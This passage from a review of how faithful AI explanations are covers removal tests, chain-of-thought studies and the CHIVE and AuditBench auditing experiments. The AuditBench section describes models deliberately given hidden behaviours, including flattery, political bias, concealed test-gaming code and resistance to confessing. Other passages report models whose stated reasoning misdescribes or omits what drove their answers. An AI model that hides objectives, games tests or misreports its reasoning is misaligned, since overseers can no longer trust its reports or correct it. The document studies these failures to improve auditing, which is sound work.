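People who used the fuller chatbot also scored higher on the answerable questions, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% for the list of contributions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so extra practice may account for part of the gain. It can't account for much of the gap between the two chatbots, because both took people about the same time. The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, so people's sense that they understood an explanation is a poor sign that they read it correctly.

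A lender could apply this by stating what its list leaves out and where to find it. If it gives the first applicant {B,C}, it might add, "This list does not rank what counted most. That ranking is on page 2." The study tested such corrections only in conversation, and a printed sentence might be less effective.

### Misreading a model's reasoning

Giving people the full text of a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because they still have to judge which parts mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people do this, using chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple math problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

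Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing.

Participants scored 29% on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but their choice was right only 40% of the time. Scores were higher for DeepSeek-R1's text (37.8%) than for Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). The score for Qwen's text is below chance, which suggests that the sentences that looked important in it often made no difference.

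These results are strong evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument. In one example, the target sentence gave the length of a sprint as 60 meters. The correct answer for which earlier sentence it depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a sentence that mentioned the 60 meters was a wrong answer. But the original problem also gave the distance, so the model could still read it there after the sentence mentioning it was deleted. Like removing the first applicant's factors one at a time, a deletion test misses any influence that has a backup.

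The finding still matters for summaries, because someone who shortens a chain of thought by keeping the sentences that look important may drop the ones that changed its course.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) traces such misreadings to the mistaken assumptions that the text contains the whole computation and that its words mean the same to the model as to the reader. It compares the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard in between. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it need not record every calculation, and some of it may be in private shorthand. The analogy explains how a text can help a model reach the right answer and still be a poor explanation of the computation, but it doesn't show how poor such explanations are in practice.

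Researchers also often assume that a model's chain of thought is a reliable account of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts. It judged that 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. A language model made these judgments from excerpts, so the share is approximate.

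### Choosing among several true lists

The methods for shortening a list gave the first applicant several different pairs of factors, and someone has to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much attribution methods disagree. Their simplest measure is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common:

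agreement = (number of factors in both top-k lists) / k

For the first applicant, ranking by points gives A and B, and ranking by points above the average gives B and C. The lists share one of their two factors, so the agreement is 1/2. A stricter measure counts a factor only if it has the same position in both lists. B is second in one list and first in the other, so the agreement is 0 by this measure.

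Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance. One of the models was a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were in roughly opposite order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs. When the methods picked out the 11 most important words in a news text, most pairs scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure of agreement. But on pictures divided into large regions, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

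In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often met explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and were asked which they would rely on. They often preferred a method because of its theory or publication date (33%), or because its explanation better matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used a personal rule such as picking a favorite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how accurately each explanation matched the model.

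Fourteen people are too few to show how common each habit is. But choosing by intuition is a bad habit even if it is rare, because it tends to remove the unusual factor that would have revealed a fault.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but a list alone doesn't show what its method measured. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would let developers control the amount of disagreement. This would leave fewer differing lists to choose from, but two methods can agree on a list that omits the deciding factor.

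### When the explainer and the reader want different things

The person selecting the facts may not share the reader's aims. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer looking for faults in a model with a bank that has refused a customer a loan. The developer benefits from an accurate explanation, but the bank benefits from one that is hard to contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the bank. People who deal with each other for years also have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would damage trust. That reason is weaker for a refusal letter, which is often a single exchange.

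Our lender could mislead an applicant this way even with its simple table. Suppose the missed payment is the factor the first applicant is most likely to dispute. The lender can list A and B and add, truthfully, that these two alone were enough for a refusal. The missed payment then looks irrelevant, although correcting it and paying off her card would get her approved.

A complicated model leaves much more room to choose among explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about one person's income and got four different sets of attributions. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. The lender also chooses the model. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched.

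They conclude that explanations of this kind can't achieve the law's aims when interests conflict. A complicated model has no single correct explanation that an examiner could compare with the lender's, so they advise examiners to test the model's decisions directly. They accept that the same methods are useful for debugging and scientific research, where everyone wants the same thing.

The argument is convincing if the lender can choose a different method for each letter. It is weaker if a regulator fixes the method, the number of reasons and the comparison group in advance. The regulator's choice might be arbitrary, but the lender could no longer pick whichever list suited it in a particular dispute. The lender would still choose the model, so the rule would work best for simple models such as a points table.

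### Filters that learn from approval

A list can also mislead without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender's software tries different pairs of factors in its letters and keeps the kind that draws the fewest complaints. For the second applicant, it could list B and C, B and D, or C and D, and every pair would be true. Most people probably accept that a high balance and a missed payment count against them, while more would object to a penalty for moving. Over thousands of letters, the software would learn to leave D out. Training that rewarded explanations readers rated highly would put the same pressure on a language model.

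This prediction is based on incentives, and none of the experiments above tested it directly. They do show that readers can reward the wrong things with their approval. The bail experts trusted a model more when the explanation left out what would have troubled them. Fernandes and colleagues found that reasoning summaries raised trust but not performance.

People's approval can still be a useful guide. Lai and colleagues' filter, built from people's opinions, helped participants reject mistakes in one comparison, though it left the unselected words visible in gray. A developer could also keep the unselected words visible, or reward explanations for how well they help readers predict the system's behavior.

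### Published examples

Researchers also choose which results to show, and they disclose that choice in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published graphs as a biased sample, drawn from the roughly one-quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight. Patel and colleagues report that they reviewed ten graphs and found two worth presenting. Bordt and colleagues illustrate their argument with the four explanations for one person and put further cases in a supplement.

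Such disclosures can change how a reader should interpret a result. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 68% of responses described a pair of explanations as mostly or completely disagreeing. The researchers state that they picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. Levy and colleagues explain that they built their deletion questions only from cases in which the rewritten sentence was either very similar to the original or very different, so their 29% doesn't cover borderline cases.

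A count such as two out of ten gives readers a rough idea of how typical an example is, and a supplement lets them check. A general warning that the examples were selected does neither. The same standard would suit system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. If a card quotes one conversation in which a model refuses a dangerous request, readers need to know how many conversations the developer examined and how it chose that one.

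### Harmless and misleading omissions

Lenders and developers can rightly reply that every explanation leaves something out, so it makes no sense to demand a complete record. Barez and colleagues criticize treating chains of thought as explanations, but they accept that a chain of thought can be faithful without putting every internal computation into words, provided it includes the critical causes. If a model justifies an answer without mentioning the hint that determined it, they call the text "actively misleading", because it describes a process that didn't produce the answer. If the model took an unmentioned shortcut, they call the text "lossy, not false" and consider it useful as long as someone validates it.

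An example from Barez and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell an omission from a false statement. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described working digit by digit and carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed two separate paths. Barez and colleagues count this as a shortcut that the model left out. It seems closer to a false statement, because the model described a method that the graph didn't show.

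The reply also doesn't settle which causes are critical. Lakkaraju and Bastani offer a more practical definition, based on the reader's decision. They call an explanation misleading if it leads someone to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. We can extend this beyond trust and call an omission misleading if the omitted fact would change what the reader predicts or decides, and harmless otherwise.

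Under this rule, the same omission can be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another. The second applicant's letter lists B and C and omits D:

| What he wants to do | With B and C only | If he also knew about D |
|---|---|---|
| Get approved next time | Pays off his card, which is enough | Does the same |
| Look for mistakes | Checks his balance and payments | Also checks his address record |
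| Decide whether to complain of discrimination | Sees no reason to | May ask why moving counts |
| Predict the result for a friend with only B and C | Expects a refusal | Realizes the lender may approve the friend |

Omitting D is harmless in the first row and misleading in the other three. A lender that doesn't know which row applies should include D.

The rule needs care because a true fact can also change a decision for the worse. Hearing about part-time work, for example, may lead the first applicant to look for a full-time job that wouldn't get her approved. Her decision should therefore be compared with the one she would make if she had seen and understood the whole record. Lakkaraju and Bastani could make this kind of comparison because their bail model was simple enough for experts to read.

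Omitted facts also need to be considered together, because omissions that each look harmless can mislead in combination. Suppose the first applicant knows the limit and the points for each factor she hears about, but the lender tells her only about her short credit history. She concludes that a longer history would have got her approved. Learning about any one or two of the other four factors wouldn't change her mind, because no two of them add up to more than 45 points. If she learned about all four, she would see that even with a longer history she would have 60 points and still be over the limit.

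Nobody can read the whole record for a language model, so an auditor can only compare a short explanation with a longer one. The auditor can't find a fact this way if both explanations omit it.

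## How can a short explanation be tested for what it leaves out?

An auditor can check an explanation against the system itself to catch omissions that comparing explanations would miss. The usual method is to change the input, or part of the network, and see whether the system reacts as the explanation implies.

### Keeping or removing the reported part

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two removal tests for models that classify text. The explanation, r, is a set of highlighted words. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the whole text x, then:

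sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted words. A low score is good, because it means those words alone lead the model to nearly the same answer. The comprehensiveness test removes the highlighted words instead. If they mattered, the model should lose confidence, so a high score is better on this test.

The lender's rule produces no probabilities, so let m be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The lender refuses anyone with 50 or more points, and the first applicant has 90.

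| Reported factors | Only these remain | Sufficiency | These are removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | 55 points, refused | 0 (pass) | 35 points, approved | 1 (pass) |
| {B,C} | 45 points, approved | 1 (fail) | 45 points, approved | 1 (pass) |
| {A} | 30 points, approved | 1 (fail) | 60 points, refused | 0 (fail) |

{A,B} passes both tests. {B,C} fails the sufficiency test, which confirms that it explains well what would have to change but not what was enough for a refusal. A is the largest factor but fails both tests on its own, so an auditor should apply the tests to the whole list rather than to each item separately.

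The sufficiency test would also have caught the omission in the second applicant's letter, because the two factors the letter listed total only 45 points. The comprehensiveness test would have missed it, because removing both factors would leave him with 10 points, low enough for approval.

An auditor should run both tests on the decision as well as the score. When a score is just a sum of points, the two results always add up to the total score (35 and 55 for {A,B}), so the second test adds no information.

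Longer lists also pass more easily, and a list of every factor passes automatically, so DeYoung and colleagues compared methods at equal lengths, averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On movie reviews, the words selected using LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.129 for those selected using the model's attention weights. The attention-based selections were closer to the words people had marked as evidence, so agreement with people was a poor guide to what the model had used.

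Removing part of an input can produce one unlike anything in the model's training data. If half the words are missing from a review, the gaps themselves may affect the model's output. The lender would have the same problem with a more complicated model, because deleting the card balance could mean entering zero, the average balance or a blank, and each might change the score differently.

### Backup components

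A list can pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test even if everything on it mattered. Suppose the first applicant also had a court judgment for debt worth 20 points, bringing her total to 110. A and B alone would still be enough for a refusal. But if the lender removed them, the other factors would total 55 points and she would be refused anyway.

Neural networks often contain backup components. If two components can each produce the answer, either one is enough on its own, so removing only one doesn't change the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites research on the "hydra effect", in which redundant pathways compensate for a component that researchers have switched off. A failed comprehensiveness test can therefore mean either that the reported component was irrelevant or that it had a backup. To tell which,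 an auditor has to find the suspected backup and remove both components together.

Removal can also give the wrong result for chains of thought. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call a chain of thought sufficient if it nearly determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the text changes the answer. If a hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the text, the chain of thought is incomplete.

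Jia and colleagues measured how necessary a model's chain of thought was by blocking the answer from drawing on it and recording how far the probabilities of different answers moved. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but Qwen's scored as less necessary. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased but do not identify the cause. One possible cause is that a model can also answer from the prompt alone, in which case blocking its chain of thought would change the probabilities little.

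Another measure, which estimated how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in each token, ranked the models in the expected order. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence for preferring that measure, but one reversed ranking is enough to show that a removal score shouldn't be used alone.

### Filters that encode the answer

A filter can pass a removal test while showing almost nothing relevant. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied filters made of two networks. A selector sees the whole picture and chooses a few pixels, and a predictor guesses the answer from them. Developers train the two together and reward them for guessing correctly from few pixels.

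On pictures of handwritten digits, one such filter showed the predictor a single pixel out of 784, and the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that reliably. The filter had already recognized the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned to read that code.

Jethani and colleagues detect this with a separate predictor called EVAL-X, which they train on randomly chosen pixels so that it cannot learn the selector's code. When EVAL-X made the predictions, accuracy on the same single pixels fell to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. Their own filter, whose predictor also learned from random selections, scored 86.7%. Training a new predictor on the original selector's choices would not have exposed the problem, because that predictor could learn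 the code too.

Jointly trained filters also tend to omit a factor that determines which other factors count. Suppose the lender had one points table for homeowners and another for renters. A filter could show three factors from the table that applied, and its predictor could use the choice of factors to identify the table. The filter could then always omit whether the applicant owned her home, although this affected every decision. On artificial data with such a factor, three jointly trained filters showed it in only 24% to 62% of cases, while the filter from Jethani and colleagues always showed it.

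Explanations in words carry the same risk. In a natural language autoencoder, one network writes a description of an activation and another rebuilds the activation from that description. These two networks also learn together, so a high reconstruction score doesn't establish that anyone else could use the text. Testing the explanation on a reader that had no part in producing it guards against this.

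### Predicting the effect of a change

Such a reader can be asked to predict something. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict what a system would do with a different input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express it as the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

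A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and 0 means it makes no difference. A negative gain means readers would have predicted better without it.

The first applicant can remove one or two of her five factors in 15 ways. Three of these would get her approved (removing A and B, A and C, or B and C), and the other 12 would leave her refused. If she knew nothing about the rule and guessed "still refused" each time, she would be right 12 times out of 15.

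| What she believes | Correct predictions out of 15 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any one or two changes will still mean a refusal | 12 | (starting point) |
| Removing either A or B is enough for approval | 9 | −1 |
| Only removing both A and B is enough | 13 | 1/3 |
| Only removing both B and C is enough | 13 | 1/3 |
| The full table of points and the limit | 15 | 1 |

The explanation {A,B} passed both removal tests, yet it makes the applicant's predictions worse if she thinks that fixing either factor will get her approved. She could easily think this if the letter lists the two factors without comment. With "you would need to change both" added, the explanation improves her predictions instead. Removal tests can't detect this problem because they cover only the factors, not how the reader interprets them.

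The result also depends on which changes the auditor asks about. If every question were about part-time work, {A,B} would look perfect. Mayne and colleagues therefore take their altered cases from real data, choosing records that differ from the original in one or two ways. They argue that random edits often produce inputs that are irrelevant or make no sense.

### CHIVE: unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

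Earlier tests of this kind mostly used planted causes, such as hints in a multiple-choice question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find natural ones. It works as follows:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
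3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's account of the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

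Each experiment produces a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurs. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifted the rate by 15 or less, and exclude claims in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each one was worth testing. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers removed those with vague causes, results that didn't repeat, or edits that changed several things at once.

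Another model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times to read the target's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

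| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied the number of tool calls or included the claims they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help. Several of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracle or the natural language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

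### A cause and an effect without a link

The predictor did use what the tools reported. In one task, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter, from 56% to 32%.

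Other outputs helped the predictor. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to say the same without the surrounding code. The descriptions repeated the phrase about optimization at every token and contained nothing specific to the surrounding code. This suggested a memorized association, and the predictor correctly raised its estimate from 25% to 72%.

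Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always mention both the feature of the prompt that an edit would change and the behavior, but almost never connect them. Of 479 true claims, only three (0.6%) had autoencoder descriptions that explicitly stated that one caused the other. Checking every token in the conversation, instead of only the ones the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%. This analysis covered one tool and used a language model as judge, though the researchers checked the statements it flagged.

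Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they gave the predictor almost no information beyond what was already in the conversation. The missing link also seems to have made the predictor conclude too often that an edit didn't matter. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

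Supporters of these tools can reply that their main value is in suggesting causes nobody had considered, but one example of this is now weaker evidence that the tool was necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubted that anyone would have guessed why Claude sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. Karvonen and colleagues described that behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, which was faulty translations in the training data. One model included the cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The researchers already knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made guessing easier.

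In CHIVE, the predictor could only read the target's activations. Editing the prompt would have let it run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would have come close to that. CHIVE's result therefore doesn't apply to methods that intervene in a network, such as the suppression tests used to check attribution graphs. It also doesn't show whether tools that trace circuits would find the missing links.

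The other limit is that every behavior in the test had a cause that someone could establish by editing the prompt. People most need these tools when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, which seems fair, but they did not test such cases.

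### Tests in which activation-reading tools helped

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it. In one game from 2025, three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI auditor so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor could chat with the model and sometimes use one additional tool before making ten guesses.

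Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. The best tools didn't use the models' internals. One that generated many varied openings for a model to continue found the behavior in 58.0% of runs across all the models, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat.

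Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. One group of models quietly opposed AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with them. It succeeded in eight runs with a list of active features and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that work by prompting.

The auditor also failed to use some good evidence. One model hid that it wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. One of its active features was for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. As in CHIVE, the tool's output included the right subject but didn't connect it to the behavior.

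Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the difference between the two kinds of test. Training a narrow behavior into a model tends to leave unusual content in its activations that has no source in the prompt, and an auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it, so pointing it out adds nothing. A tool that is good at finding out-of-place content may therefore be poor at deciding which of several ordinary details mattered.

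### Predictions from a model's own explanations

Mayne and colleagues got a more positive result when they asked models to explain their own answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

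The explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. But 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

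That explanation omitted the influence of gender, although such omissions weren't typical in the study. On the income data, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race and sex didn't. The gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Much of the benefit may come from having any sensible explanation. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes kept roughly 90% of the benefit. The small remainder suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on identical data to predict their own and each other's behavior and found no such advantage, so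 the question is still open.

The difference between the main results of CHIVE and Mayne and colleagues is easier to explain, because they tested different things:

- Without an explanation, the predictors in the study of self-explanations saw only a short case and a yes or no. CHIVE's predictor had the whole conversation, including the model's full response, so there was less for an explanation to add.
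- A self-explanation states a reason and links it to the answer. Descriptions of activations seldom do.
- Each short case had a handful of known factors, any of which might matter. CHIVE selected behavior because it was unexpected, so the obvious reason was more likely to be wrong.

The two results are compatible. Someone who sees only the model's decision can benefit from its stated reasons, especially on routine questions, but an auditor who has read the full conversation shouldn't expect a description of the activations to improve her predictions.

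The reader's ability matters too. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, and the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation should therefore be tested on readers like those who will use it, but none of these experiments used people as predictors.

A single run can also mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because a model can answer and explain the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness on two models by considering a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. Its gain would be 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, but the actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. CHIVE reduces the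 problem by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt.

### Comparison with a random network

Passing a test means little if a meaningless explanation would also pass. In the loan example, two of the ten possible pairs of factors pass both removal tests. Three pass the comprehensiveness test, so a lender that picked a pair at random would have a 30% chance of passing it.

DeYoung and colleagues compared words ranked by attention weights with words ranked at random. On a task that involves judging how two sentences are related, the attention rankings scored 0.583 for sufficiency, where lower is better. Random rankings scored 0.487, so the attention weights did worse than chance.

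A stricter comparison replaces the system itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately ran thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, so a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper reports a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers set its weights at random, so it had learned nothing about movies or opinions. They gave it 300 sentences from movie reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether each sentence was positive or negative. Many patterns passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple classifier using the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because even a random network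 preserves some information about which words are in the sentence.

A standard statistical correction would remove the false patterns, but it wouldn't help where a random network matches a result that is well above chance. The paper therefore recommends running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting how much better the real network does. Researchers can also randomize one part of the network or use a copy from early in training to see whether a finding depends on what the model learned later. For classifiers that read activations, such comparisons eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

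Researchers have found apparently meaningful features in random networks, so a sensible-sounding feature label in an attribution graph is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

The paper calls the comparison "a low bar". A method may pass it and still produce several incompatible explanations that fit the system equally well, as happens when a network has backup components. The comparison rules out explanations that don't depend on the system's training, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether a genuine explanation has left out something important.

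### Disclosing the remainder

Whoever produces an explanation can make its omissions easier to find by stating how much it leaves unexplained. A letter listing A and B could include the fact that together they account for 55 of the first applicant's 90 points. A researcher can report how much of an attribution graph's influence runs through error nodes, or how much variation is lost when an activation is converted into a description.

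The lender should report the result of the sufficiency test alongside the share, because a letter can cover most of the points and still fail the test, as the second applicant's did. That letter would have been more useful if it had added, "These two factors alone would not have led to a refusal." The lender can check this automatically by running the test before it sends the letter.

Publishing the selection rule lets outsiders check which facts it narrowly excluded. For example, an auditor who knows that a program stopped after covering 80% of the influence in an attribution graph can rerun it with a higher threshold.

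Examples need to be chosen by a rule as well. Karvonen and colleagues present four investigations that they describe as hand-selected and link to 20 more chosen at random. They also released the claims they filtered out and the filtering code, so others can repeat the analysis with different filters.

A small random sample can miss rare omissions. If 5% of a lender's letters omit a factor that decided the case, a random sample of 20 letters has a 64% chance of including at least one such letter, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If only 1% of letters have the fault, an auditor needs about 300 for the same 95% chance. She can find such letters faster by also checking applicants who were only just refused, since a small omitted factor is most likely to have decided those cases. She should report those results separately, because including them would make the fault look more common than it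 is.
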